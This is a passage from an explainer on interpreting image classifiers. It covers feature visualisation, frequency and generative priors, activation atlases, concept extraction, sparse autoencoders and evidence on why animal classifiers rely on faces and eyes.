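| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 4.35 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 5 |

The frog parts grow quickly until eye + toes passes 1. After that, only the leaf can raise the score, so it keeps growing. The finished image has a whole leaf and an incomplete frog, even though the leaf is worth only one point out of five. A feature's prominence in a class visualisation is therefore a poor guide to how much it contributes to the score.

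The target can be a unit's activation at one position, the same unit's activation over the whole image, or a class score. Google's DeepDream pictures used a broader target, strong activation anywhere in a layer. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) set the standard method, and most of its images show what activates one unit over the whole image.

A simpler way to study a unit is to find the ImageNet photographs that activate it most, which show the range of things it responds to. But if the top ten all show a frog on a leaf, they don't show whether the unit responds to the frog or the leaf. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation can separate the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany them, because the search does not favour adding a leaf unless the leaf raises the unit's activation.

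### Why the result looks like noise

Plain gradient ascent on a real network usually produces something like coloured static rather than a recognisable frog, yet the network scores this image very highly. If the search runs long enough, traces of what the unit normally detects appear, but the static still dominates the picture.

Part of the reason is the number of pixels. Suppose the class score has an average derivative of only 0.001 with respect to each of the 150,528 numbers in the image. Changing every number by 0.01 in the favourable direction would then raise the score by about 1.5 without any object having to appear, provided the derivatives stayed roughly constant. The same sensitivity makes it possible to change the network's label for a photograph by altering it too faintly for a person to notice. Photographs altered in this way are called adversarial examples.

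The static also typically has values that alternate between neighbouring pixels. Olah and colleagues say that nobody fully understands why, but they think an important part of the cause is the way convolutional networks shrink the image. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the pixels between them once. The gradient therefore tends to be larger at every second pixel, and these differences add up over hundreds of steps into a fine pattern. Pooling, which summarises a small block of activations as one number (often the largest), has a similar effect.

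Such patterns do activate the network, but they hardly ever occur in photographs, so they can't explain why it labels photographs as it does.

### Remedies within the search

One remedy is to penalise fine patterns directly. R can measure total variation, which is how much neighbouring pixels differ, or the program can blur the image slightly after each step. Both methods also suppress sharp edges, which many units respond to. A filter that smooths flat areas while preserving edges reduces this problem. Smoothing the gradient instead of the image also helps, because fine detail can still build up if successive gradients reinforce it.

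If the program moves the image at random before each step, the changes that would build a checkerboard of single pixels tend to cancel out, while those that build an eye add up. The checkerboard depends on exact alignment with the network's filters, and a shift of one pixel swaps its light and dark squares. An eye 40 pixels wide looks almost the same after that shift. Even small random changes have a large effect. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels.

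Another remedy changes how the program stores the image. A mathematical operation called the Fourier transform rewrites any picture as a sum of wave patterns, like stripes of various widths and angles. Broad stripes are low frequencies and fine stripes are high frequencies. In photographs the low frequencies are much stronger. The program keeps a list z with an entry for each wave, multiplies each entry by a fixed weight w that is larger for broader stripes, and converts the result back into pixels:

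x = F⁻¹(w × z).

The search then adjusts z instead of the pixels. If two waves have equal gradients in the image, a wave with weight 10 moves 100 times as far in one step as a wave with weight 1. This is because the program multiplies by the weight twice, once when it computes the gradient for z and again when it converts z back to pixels. Broad shapes therefore develop before fine static. The highest possible class score doesn't change, but the search takes a different path towards it. Olah and colleagues report that the images look better and develop faster. They couldn't tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also changes the image it ends on.

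These remedies worked well for the networks of 2017 but poorly for deeper ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used this Fourier method with a vision transformer to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, the images had far more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. Older networks such as VGG did not show this excess. In the newer networks, giving extra weight to low frequencies had only delayed the high-frequency noise.

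Their method, MACO, prevents the excess altogether. Each wave has a magnitude, which is how strong its stripes are, and a phase, which is where the stripes lie. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs such as ImageNet and lets the search change only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r × exp(iφ)), with r fixed and φ adjustable.

The search can move fine detail around but can't add more. This constraint halves the number of values to adjust and removes the need for a penalty. The only random changes needed are added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average. The search runs for 256 steps.

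Fel and colleagues showed the images to six other classifiers to check that they didn't work only on the network used to make them. For images made with a vision transformer, the other classifiers gave the intended label to 48% to 84% of MACO's images, compared with 25% to 62% of those made with the earlier Fourier method. This suggests that the images contain evidence that many networks use, but that evidence could still be a spurious cue, because networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same cue.

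MACO also did better on a measure of how closely the images resembled ImageNet photographs of the same class. Resemblance is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. If a network recognised tree frogs only by their leaves, a faithful class visualisation would show leaves and might score poorly on resemblance. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing a spurious feature may require an image that departs from the frequencies of natural photographs. The image that the network scores highest is not the one that a person finds easiest to recognise. In one of their experiments, removing the transparency mask, the crops and the noise more than doubled the class score, from 5.12 to 11.7, but made the images less like photographs.

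### Searching with a generative model

A stronger remedy limits the search to pictures that a generative model can produce, which makes the results look like photographs. The model, G, turns a short list of numbers z into a picture, and the program searches for the z that gives G(z) the highest target value. The network under study still supplies the gradient, but the generative model's training determines which pictures the search can find.

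Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture in many small steps. DiffExplainer (2025) adjusts the numerical form of the model's text prompt until the resulting pictures activate the target. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhou, Luo and colleagues object that prompts can guide the model only towards pictures that words can describe, and many features inside a network can't be described well in words.

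They propose to leave out the prompt. Let p(x) be how common an image is among natural photographs and s(x) how strongly it activates a feature. Their method, EnergyDPS, aims to draw images from

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(βs(x)).

With β = 0 the result is an ordinary photograph, and a larger β makes images that activate the feature more common. Suppose that 1% of photographs activate a feature with strength 5 and the other 99% don't activate it at all. With β = 1, the first group makes up 60% of the drawn images, because 0.01 × exp(5) is about 1.48 and 0.99 × exp(0) is 0.99. With β = 2, it makes up more than 99%. In practice, the diffusion model stands in for p(x). At each denoising step, the program estimates the finished picture, computes the gradient of the feature's activation at that estimate, and shifts the picture slightly in that direction.

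This method draws typical images, whereas the usual search looks for the single best one, which can be very unusual. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet almost every real sequence has about 60 heads. Similarly, every part of a class visualisation can favour the class even though the combination never occurs in real images.

Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 features in DINOv3, a network that Meta trained on images without labels. They tuned the methods so that their images activated the features about equally, at around 15 to 16.5 on average. EnergyDPS scored higher on image quality, and raters found its images easier to interpret, but it was slower and needed more memory. Because the images activate the features, they are examples of what the features respond to, but better image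 quality does not show that everything in them matters to the network.

### How the prior affects the picture

Assumptions about what images look like, whether they come from a penalty, a frequency rule or a generative model, are called a prior. Even a simple penalty is one. Zhou and colleagues show this by rewriting the usual search. Maximising s(x) − λR(x) is equivalent to finding the most probable image when probability is proportional to

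exp(s(x)) × exp(−λR(x)).

The second factor acts as a claim about which images are common, and it has nothing to do with the network.

In the invented frog example, the network gives the same score to an image with a whole eye and no toes, one with whole toes and no eye, and one with half of each. If we subtract the penalty eye² + toes² + leaf² from the score, a version of the squared-pixel penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used, the best image has half an eye, half the toes and half a leaf. The even split between eye and toes comes from the penalty, because two halves have a smaller sum of squares than one whole part.

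With a generative model, the effect is larger and harder to notice. If a network recognised tree frogs only by their eyes, a diffusion model trained on photographs would still generate a complete frog, with green skin, toes and perhaps a leaf, because those usually appear together. A person looking at the picture might conclude that the network had learned the whole animal.

Zhou and colleagues give an example of outside guidance, rather than the feature, changing what the images show. They kept one feature's activation between about 16 and 18 while increasing how well the images matched a fixed text, as scored by CLIP, and the content of the images changed a great deal. They warn that their own method may also favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural evidence that the network uses.

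Olah and colleagues place these methods on a spectrum by the strength of their prior. With no prior, the search ends in static, and with a very strong one it amounts to looking through real photographs. Stronger priors make the images more readable but make it harder to tell which parts come from the network. Editing the picture can test a doubtful part. If someone paints over the generated frog's body and the class score stays the same, the body probably came from the prior. The score could also stay the same because the body and another part are each enough on their own, as with the eye and toes.

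### One image may show only one facet

A dog classifier has to recognise both a close-up of a face and a whole dog from the side. These views look very different, but either can produce a high class score. Each run of gradient ascent ends at one high-scoring image, usually of the view that is easier to build from noise, and repeated runs often end at similar images. If the class visualisation for "tree frog" shows a face from the front, then a face can raise the score, but the network may not need one and may still recognise a frog photographed from behind.

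One remedy is to start the search from several photographs that differ from one another. Another, which Olah and colleagues use, is to make several images at once and reward differences between them:

maximise Σ S(xⱼ) − μ × (similarity among the images x₁, x₂, …),

where μ sets the strength of the reward. In one case, the ordinary image for a unit showed two eyes under downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. The varied set included images without eyes and one with upward-curving edges. What they shared was fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, and one of them showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. The single image would have supported a claim about faces that was wrong for this unit.

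Another unit responded to several kinds of ball. Such a unit could respond to a billiard ball, and its activation would then count towards the listed classes that use it.

The reward for variety can add unrelated details, such as eyes, because they make the images differ. It can also blend kinds of object that a person would keep apart, such as soccer balls and golf balls.

Some units respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one that responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. They concluded that single units may not be the right parts of a network to interpret. One can instead look at combinations of units. If a layer has 512 units, their activations at one position are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. A combination of units is a direction in that space, and the program can make an image for it in the same way as for a single unit. Adding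 the direction of a "black and white" unit to that of a "mosaic" unit produced a black-and-white mosaic. But there are infinitely many directions, and Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they had almost no idea how to choose the meaningful ones.

### Activation atlases

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, used photographs to choose which directions to visualise. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations of one layer at one random position in each, which gave a million lists of up to several hundred numbers. They used a program called UMAP to arrange the lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the lists in each cell and synthesised an image for each average.

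They also estimated which labels each cell supports. If h is the list of activations at one position, its effect on the score of class c is roughly

h · ∂S(c)/∂h,

the sum of each activation multiplied by its derivative. This resembles Grad-CAM without the step that averages the gradient over positions, and it can fail under saturation for the same reason.

In the atlas of a middle layer, one corner contains images that look like animal heads, with eyes, fur and noses more typical of mammals in general than of particular species. Further down, the images show fur and backs, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then ground without animals, and finally beaches and water. Some cells that show only water support the label "starfish" or "hippopotamus". An atlas can therefore reveal possible spurious cues without anyone having to guess them in advance.

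An atlas can also be limited to one class by fading out the cells that contribute little to its score. For "fireboat", the images from a late layer look almost like whole fireboats, whereas a somewhat earlier layer has separate groups for windows, cranes and water. The windows group supports "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat", so windows alone can't distinguish the two classes, but the water behind a fireboat helps. Comparing two classes this way also led the researchers to predict that pasting a baseball into a picture of a grey whale could change its label to "great white shark".

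The atlas is the same for every photograph. To explain a single photograph, such as the one of the tree frog, a user can lay a grid of synthesised images over it, one for each position in the chosen layer. Each image shows the combination of features active at that position, which a heatmap does not show. Over the frog's eye, the image might show a generic eye or a glossy ball. The grid includes active features that have no effect on the "tree frog" score, so the user also needs each position's estimated effect on that score.

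Averaging can also mislead, because a cell that mixes two different features can produce an image of neither. The result depends on the grid size and the settings of the mapping program. The atlas doesn't show that each list is a combination of simpler parts, and its makers found no way to match positions between the atlases of different layers.

### CRAFT's concepts

CRAFT, a method that Fel, Picard and others published in 2023, recovers some of these parts. It collects activations from pictures of one class and looks for a small number of directions, called concepts, that rebuild them. The mathematical tool is non-negative matrix factorisation:

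A ≈ U × V.

Each row of A holds the activations for one piece of an image. Each row of V is a concept, and U records how much of each concept every piece contains. No entry in U or V can be negative, so concepts can't cancel each other. Suppose a layer has three units, an "eye" concept is (2, 1, 0) and a "wet skin" concept is (0, 1, 1). A piece of the frog photograph with activations (4, 3, 1) then contains two parts of "eye" and one part of "wet skin".

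CRAFT marks where each concept occurs, producing one heatmap per concept. For the tree frog photograph, it might return one map for eyes, one for skin and one for leaves, each with a measure of the concept's importance for the class. Fel and colleagues show a MACO image for each concept next to pieces of real photographs that activate the concept strongly. If the synthesised image and the real pieces suggest different names for the concept, any name given to it is doubtful.

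The public website *LENS Project* presents the results, with a page for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, such as "tree frog" and "pool table". Billiard balls have no page because they are not a class. Each page shows the ten most important concepts for the class in a ResNet50, illustrated with synthesised images and pieces of photographs. For "espresso", the concepts include black coffee, foam, latte art patterns and the cup's handle, which the site calls a bias. A concept with an importance of 30% contributes 30% of the total class score, summed over the pictures that the network put in that class.

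This percentage describes the whole class, so a concept for leaves could have an importance of 30% for "tree frog" and still contribute nothing to the score of a frog sitting on glass. The site also covers only one network. If its "pool table" page showed a concept of balls on green cloth, the O'Reilly article's comparison of the frog's eyes and hands to billiard balls would be more plausible. But an Inception network labelled the frog, and it may have learned different concepts from the same photographs.

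### Feature accentuation

Feature accentuation, the method that *Feature Accentuation* (2024) introduces, starts the search from the photograph itself instead of noise. It exaggerates whatever in the photograph raises the target while keeping the rest recognisable. If x₀ is the original photograph and h(x) is the list of activations in a chosen layer, the program maximises

S(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖.

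The second term penalises distance from the original, which the program measures by comparing the two images' activations inside the network. The program applies the same random change τ, usually a crop, to both images so that the comparison stays aligned, and each step averages over 16 such crops.

With a small λ, new objects can appear all over the picture, and with a large λ nothing visible changes. The result also depends on what the penalty compares. If it compares pixels, the program makes faint changes everywhere. If it compares an early layer, the changes concentrate on details that already affect the target, but using a very late layer lets distortions back in.

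The method is most useful for explaining wrong labels. One network labelled a barber shop as a truck. Accentuating "truck" in the image turned the folds of a curtain into the side of a lorry, which suggests the network had responded to the folds. Accentuating "chainsaw" in a picture of archery made the arrows' orange tips look like the handle and their grey shafts like the blade.

The user could accentuate "pool table" in the tree frog photograph. If the O'Reilly article is right, the eyes and fingertips should become more like balls. If the green background produced the "pool table" score, the background might turn into smooth cloth while the eyes stayed the same.

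There are two ways to misread the result. An image that already contains the target feature at full strength won't change, because the search starts at a peak. Accentuating "tree frog" would alter nothing in the invented photograph, where the eye, toes and leaf are all complete. But an image unrelated to the target may change a lot. *Feature Accentuation* shows an iguana made to resemble a school bus, although "school bus" was among the labels the original photograph had most suppressed. A person who saw only the altered image might think the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana.

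The proposed solution is to combine the image with a saliency map, so that changes show only where the original photograph supported the target. The map needs the same scale as the maps of many other photographs, because a map scaled to its own brightest spot will have a bright spot even if the photograph lacks the feature.

A further test compared activations throughout the network. Activations from ordinary class visualisations correlated poorly with those from real photographs of the class, while activations from accentuated photographs correlated with them even better than the real photographs' activations did with one another. This is partly because the search starts from a photograph and the penalty keeps the image close to it in one of the layers. Still, the result suggests that accentuated images are less likely to reach a high score through patterns of activation that no photograph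 produces.

### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT finds separate concepts for each class. A sparse autoencoder learns one large set of features for all images. It is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of a layer while the classifier itself stays fixed. Given a list of activations a, it computes feature strengths f and uses them to rebuild the list:

f = max(0, Wa + b), and a ≈ Df + d.

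W, b, D and d are numbers that training sets. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. In a common version, training minimises

‖a − (Df + d)‖² + μ × Σ fⱼ.

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second rewards using few features at a time.

The second term is included because of a problem called superposition. A network can represent more features than it has units if several features share a unit and seldom occur together. This may explain why the unit responded to both animal faces and car bodies. Suppose the direction for "animal face" is (1, 1, 0) and the direction for "car body" is (1, 0, 1). The first unit is active for both, so its activation alone doesn't show which feature is present. But activations of (3, 3, 0) across the three units are three times the "animal face" direction, with no "car body" component. A sparse autoencoder that has learned the two directions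 can recover this.

Zhou and colleagues used a variant of the autoencoder, called a transcoder, on DINOv3. One of the transcoder's features appeared to respond to heart shapes and another to wing-like patterns. These descriptions are the researchers' summaries of the images, and nobody has a correct answer to check them against. The learned features are also an approximation, so the explanation leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

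For the tree frog photograph, a sparse autoencoder would return a list of active features with their strengths at each position. A heatmap for each feature shows where it is active, and photographs that activate it, or a synthesised image, show what it responds to. The list doesn't show how the features affect the label. To find out, a user can multiply each feature's strength by the derivative of the class score with respect to that strength, or set the feature to zero, rebuild the activations and rerun the rest of the network.

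A user could test directly whether the heart in the frog photograph raised the score for "balloon" by using a sparse autoencoder trained on the network that produced the label. They could look for a feature that responds to heart shapes, check whether it is active where the heart appears, and see whether the score falls when the feature's strength is set to zero.

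## Why do animal labels depend so heavily on faces and eyes?

Fong and Vedaldi noticed that in their deletion masks for pictures of animals, faces seemed to matter more than appendages such as feet. The mask for a Pekinese, for example, picked out the dog's face. A few striking examples can mislead, so they tested the idea on several thousand photographs.

### Eyes against feet

"Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation" used ImageNet photographs in which annotators had marked the visible eyes and feet of vertebrate animals. The study kept classes with at least 10 photographs that had both a marked eye and a marked foot, which left 3,558 photographs from 76 classes. For each photograph, it learned a mask that blurred as little of the picture as possible while lowering the probability that GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) assigned to the label. It then averaged the mask's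 values in a 5 by 5 window around each marked eye and foot.

Mask values run from 0 (fully blurred) to 1 (untouched), so a low value means high importance. In all 76 classes, the average value was lower at the eyes than at the feet. The average at the feet was 3.82 times the average at the eyes for tigers (25 photographs), but only 1.07 times for bison (22 photographs). The bison's eyes and feet therefore mattered about equally, but the ratio doesn't show whether both mattered a lot or hardly at all.

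A result that holds in all 76 classes is very unlikely to be chance. But all the classes share one network and one method, and a bias in the method could push every class in the same direction. For example, the search for a mask starts from a circle of blur in the middle of the picture, which would favour the eyes if they tend to lie closer to the middle than the feet do. The mask is also coarse, with each value covering 8 by 8 pixels, and the program smooths the result further. A low value at an eye may therefore come partly from the importance of the forehead or muzzle, so the result is better evidence about heads than about eyes alone.

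The test also compares only two places on the animal. A tiger's eyes could matter more than its feet, but the stripes on its flank could matter more than both. A strong response on the head also doesn't prove that the head supplied most of the evidence. In Achtibat and colleagues' picture of a northern flicker, for example, the largest contribution came from a unit that responded to the dotted plumage.

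It is unclear whether the test included frogs. They were eligible, since they are vertebrates and ImageNet has three classes of them, but Fong and Vedaldi name only tigers and bison in their article and put the results for individual classes in a supplement. *AnchorNet* (2017) describes what appears to be the same set of annotations as covering 100 ImageNet animals, including reptiles, which doesn't settle the question. The tree frog's saliency map fits the pattern that Fong and Vedaldi found, but we can't assume their result holds for tree frogs.

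### Hiding the face and showing only the face

A better test would compare the face with the rest of the image by hiding the whole face, recording how far the class score falls, and then showing the network only the face. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) used this design for networks that identify people from images of their bodies. The researchers put a black box over each face that their software detected, and in a separate test showed the networks only the cropped faces. The results suggested that these networks used information in the face, and that the face contributed relatively more when image quality was poor. On cropped faces, however, they did much worse than a network trained to identify people by their faces.

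For animals, the two halves of this experiment could easily give different answers. In the invented frog classifier, with the score 4 × min(1, eye + toes) + leaf, hiding only the eye leaves the score at 5, while showing only the eye gives 4. If a real classifier behaved like this, "it recognises frogs by their eyes" would be true in the sense that the eye alone produces most of the score, but false if it meant that the score depends on the eye being visible.

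Some results are only limited evidence that classifiers rely on faces. *Perspectives on individual animal identification from biology and computer vision* (2021) describes a system that told captive pandas apart by classifying their faces. Grad-CAM maps showed that the areas around the eyes and nose influenced its output most. Because the system classified faces, this result doesn't show that the face matters more than the body. It also may not apply to species labels, since telling one panda from another is a different task from telling a panda from another kind of bear.

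*Image feature embedding with a deep learning framework improves genome-wide association studies* applied Grad-CAM to a convolutional network and a vision transformer given photographs of dog breeds. Activations were substantially greater on the dog than on the background in 99.08% of images for the convolutional network and 93.98% for the transformer. The researchers took this as evidence that the networks had learned about the dogs rather than the backgrounds. The comparison doesn't separate the head from the body, so it doesn't show whether the networks relied on faces.

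### Units that respond to faces

Networks trained on ImageNet develop units that respond to faces even though "face" isn't one of the labels. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, wrote a program that displays a network's activations live while the user moves things in front of a webcam. Their network was nearly identical to AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. Unit 151, one of 256 in a late layer, responded to the faces of people, a cat and lions, even when the size, pose, lighting or surroundings changed.

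Yosinski and colleagues think the network learned to detect faces because they provide useful partial information for choosing a label. A single face unit could help identify many of the 398 animal classes. It could help the network distinguish a cat from a computer keyboard, its top two labels for one of their pictures, but would be little help in distinguishing a cat from a lion, since it responds to both. That requires more specific features. Another unit in the same layer responded strongly to the cat's face, and the images synthesised for it showed catlike fur and ears. Human faces may also help the network recognise objects that people hold or wear.

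The tool also showed that a name such as "face unit" can mislead. All nine training photographs that most strongly activated unit 151 showed human faces, so anyone who looked only at those would have missed its response to animals. Another unit responded most strongly to dog faces but also responded to flowers on a blanket, and none of its top nine photographs contained flowers.

Researchers could test whether unit 151 affects animal labels by setting its activation to zero and seeing which class scores fall. If the scores barely changed, the network might have other units that supply the same information, or it might rely on something other than faces.

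### How a network builds a dog's head

A unit that responds to dog heads might only be detecting snouts, or the kind of fur that grows on heads. One way to find out is to look at the weights that feed into it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call a group of features and the weights connecting them a circuit. Activity in an earlier unit excites a later one if the weight between them is positive, and inhibits it if the weight is negative. *Zoom In* reports that InceptionV1, the design that Fong and Vedaldi tested, assembles a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

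*Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* describes one unit as a detector of dog heads from any angle. The unit's feature visualisation combines parts of a head in an arrangement that no real head could have, and the photographs that activate it support the interpretation. The essay also proposes testing such a unit with pictures of a 3D model of a dog's head at different angles. According to a reader's notes on the essay, the network has separate paths for heads facing left and right, and then combines them. A unit that receives positive weights from both paths can respond to a dog facing either way.

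This evidence is more detailed than a heatmap can give, because it shows which simpler features the head detector depends on. It explains how the network detects a head, but not how much the head counts towards "Pekinese" or "Pomeranian". Finding that out requires following the weights through to the class scores, or removing the unit and measuring the effect.

Some units also respond to several parts of an animal. Olah and colleagues discuss one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If this unit raises the score for a cat, its activation alone doesn't show whether the evidence came from the face or the legs, though the activation's position on the grid might.

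### Face features without animals in the training data

If a network learned its face features from animal photographs, removing those photographs from its training data should weaken those features. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with five convolutional networks in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*. They trained each network on objects, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer to separate faces from objects. Retraining could therefore change only how the network combined the features supplied by the frozen layers.

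In their first experiment, the frozen layers came from five networks trained on ImageNet, all of which separated new faces from new objects with more than 97% accuracy. The researchers then used 300 photographs of pareidolia, in which objects such as buildings or food happen to look like faces. The networks labelled 13% to 20% of these as faces, compared with 5% to 7% of ordinary objects. Turning real faces upside down lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, a version of the inversion effect that psychologists find in people.

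Zhao and colleagues say that these networks had never been trained on human faces, because ImageNet's makers had blurred them. This is true only if the downloaded weights came from training on the blurred photographs. Zhao and colleagues cite a March 2021 announcement of the blurring, but Yosinski and colleagues describe the 2012 edition of ImageNet as containing many images with faces.

In the second experiment, the researchers had more control because they trained the networks themselves. They used Caltech-256, an image collection with 256 object categories. Eight assistants helped remove the pictures of people, and the researchers made two training sets, one with the animal images and one without them. The table below shows how often each network labelled face-like objects as faces, with the rate for ordinary objects in brackets.

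| Network | Trained with animal images | Gap | Trained without animal images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet169 | 47% (38%) | 9 points | 52% (41%) | 11 points |
| ResNet101 | 24% (11%) | 13 points | 29% (24%) | 5 points |
| VGG16 | 37% (31%) | 6 points | 38% (35%) | 3 points, not significant |
| VGG13 | 37% (31%) | 6 points | 37% (31%) | 6 points |
| VGG11 | 38% (32%) | 6 points | 37% (35%) | 2 points, not significant |

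The effect remained statistically significant in three of the five networks, but not in VGG11 or VGG16. However, only ResNet101 showed a significant difference between the two training sets. Across all five networks, animal images made the effect slightly stronger. The inversion effect also remained in every network except DenseNet169.

Most of these networks labelled about a third of ordinary objects as faces (the numbers in brackets), far more than the networks in the first experiment did. Small differences between them are harder to interpret because they were poor face detectors to begin with. Removing 48 animal categories also made the training data less varied, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may have made the networks less robust.

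A third experiment retrained the last layer of each network to recognise 1,000 people. Networks first trained on ImageNet averaged 34% accuracy, and those first trained on Caltech-256 averaged 20%. Guessing would give 0.1%.

These results suggest that features learned from ordinary objects are already close to what a network needs for faces. The networks did have some training on faces, though, because their last layer learned from 12,880 pictures of them. The experiments don't test whether an animal classifier relies on faces, but they make it less likely that such reliance requires a special mechanism. A network that has useful face features early in training could come to depend on them wherever they help to predict the label.

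### Possible causes

Heads may be the best place to find differences between similar animals, and ImageNet's labels require an unusual number of such distinctions. *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep* counts 120 dog breeds among the labels, close to the 118 counted earlier, and notes that there is no category for humans. A classifier can't choose between breeds using a feature that all dogs share.

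A small invented example shows the effect. Suppose a list has only two labels, both breeds of dog, with the scores

S(A) = 3 × fur + 2 × pointed ears, and S(B) = 3 × fur + 2 × floppy ears.

In a photograph of breed A, fur and pointed ears are both 1 and floppy ears are 0. Breed A scores 5 and the other breed scores 3, so softmax gives A a probability of 88%. Fur contributes 3 points to each score, so removing it leaves the probability at 88%. Removing the pointed ears makes the scores equal and lowers the probability to 50%. A saliency map of A's class score would therefore mark the fur more strongly than the ears, while a map of A's probability would mark only the ears.

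Fong and Vedaldi's masks lowered the label's probability, so their method favours parts that distinguish an animal from those with which it is most easily confused. Some of the advantage of eyes over feet may come from using the probability. Repeating the test with the class score instead would show how much. A more thorough experiment would train two copies of a network on the same photographs, one with a separate label for each breed and one with the single label "dog", and compare how much each relied on heads.

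There is good evidence that networks treat similar species alike. Filus and Domańska (2025), in *How CNNs and ViTs perceive similarities between categories*, compared the final-layer weights for each class in 42 networks. In all five networks whose nearest classes they list, the two classes closest to "tiger shark" were "white shark" and "hammerhead". When two classes have similar weights, the choice between them depends on the few features whose weights differ. The weights alone don't show whether those features belong to the head.

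The results for individual classes could roughly test whether heads matter because they separate similar animals. If they do, the ratio of feet to eyes should be higher for animals with many close relatives on the list. The figures for tigers and bison can't establish this, since two classes are too few and the animals differ in many other ways. Tigers also have stripes, which would distinguish them from lions even without the face.

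Another possible cause is pose. A tiger's outline changes when it stands, lies down, runs or curls up, but its eyes, nose and mouth stay in nearly the same arrangement. *Detect What You Can* (2014) describes its six animal categories as highly deformable, and its system detects body parts as well as whole animals. This shows that engineers considered changing shape a problem, but it doesn't show that a network trained only on labels solves it by relying on heads. Heads also look different from different angles, which may be why InceptionV1 has separate paths for heads that face left and right. An experiment could test the pose explanation by using 3D models to vary body pose and head angle independently in the training pictures. If the explanation is right, a network trained on animals whose bodies stay in one pose while their heads turn should rely less on heads.

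The way people photograph animals may also contribute. Photographers tend to focus on an animal's face, place it prominently and wait until the animal looks at the camera. A network trained on such pictures has more opportunities to learn the face than the feet, which may be hidden by grass or cropped out. Fong and Vedaldi's test used only photographs in which an eye and a foot were visible, but GoogLeNet's training photographs had no such restriction. Researchers could test this explanation by cropping the training photographs so that heads and bodies appear equally often and at similar sizes, retraining the network, and repeating the comparison on a fixed set of test photographs.

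Eyes may also be easy to detect because they are small, often dark and round, and usually contrast with their surroundings. Dynamically Typed, a newsletter that covered later work by Olah's group, reports that the first five layers of InceptionV1 already contain eye detectors and crude detectors for very small heads. Early detection could matter because Hermann and colleagues found that how easily a feature can be extracted influences whether a network uses it. An early detector for dark, shiny, round things might also respond to a billiard ball, so the frog's eyes could raise the score for "pool table" without resembling whole billiard balls. This is a guess about the network in the O'Reilly example.

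| Possible cause | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Heads separate similar animals | Less reliance on heads if breeds share one label | Similar classes have similar weights, but the differences are not tied to heads |
| Heads vary less with pose | Less reliance if bodies are rigid and heads vary | Animal bodies are highly deformable |
| Photographers frame faces | Less reliance if training photographs show bodies and heads equally | A plausible account of how people take photographs |
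| Eyes are easy to detect | Less reliance if eyes are harder to extract | Eye detectors appear in early layers |

None of the studies described here changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed. Zhao and colleagues altered the training data, but they tested where face features come from, not why animal labels depend on them. The factors could also reinforce one another. For example, if photographers frame their shots around faces, a network gets more training in telling breeds apart by their heads.

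### Comparison with people

People and networks respond differently to things that merely look like animals or faces. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* examines objects made in the shape of animals. The human visual system tends to represent these objects as if they were real animals, whereas networks trained on ImageNet tend to do the opposite. Training a network explicitly to categorise the objects as animals moved its representations towards the human pattern, but several other kinds of training based on properties of human vision did not.

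The pareidolia results support the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues chose photographs that were supposed to look like faces and had 30 people check them, yet the ImageNet networks labelled at most 20% as faces. However, the people said whether a picture looked like a face, while the networks had to choose between "face" and "object", and "object" is the correct answer for a face-like building. Both findings may occur because a network's response to a face depends heavily on real skin or fur, and less on the arrangement of eyes and mouth. Neither study tests those two factors separately.

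Agreement is closer on typicality, or how good an example of a category something is. People consider a golden retriever a more typical dog than a hairless Chihuahua. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (2024) describes two ways to measure such judgements. Researchers can ask people to list members of a category, usually for 30 seconds, and count how many people name each one, or ask them to rate each member on a scale, for example from 1 (very typical) to 7 (very atypical).

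Filus and Domańska (2025), in *What is the doggest dog?*, looked for the most and least typical members of everyday categories according to networks trained on ImageNet. A machine-written summary of the paper reports that the 42 networks, which included convolutional networks, vision transformers and hybrids, agreed with one another to a significant degree and largely matched human judgements.

People and networks could agree in this way while using different parts of a picture. A network that recognised dogs by their fur and a person who recognised them by their faces could both rank the golden retriever above the hairless Chihuahua. To compare them directly, researchers could show people and networks the same photographs with the face hidden, then with only the face visible, and record how often each named the animal correctly.

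## When do texture and surroundings decide the label?

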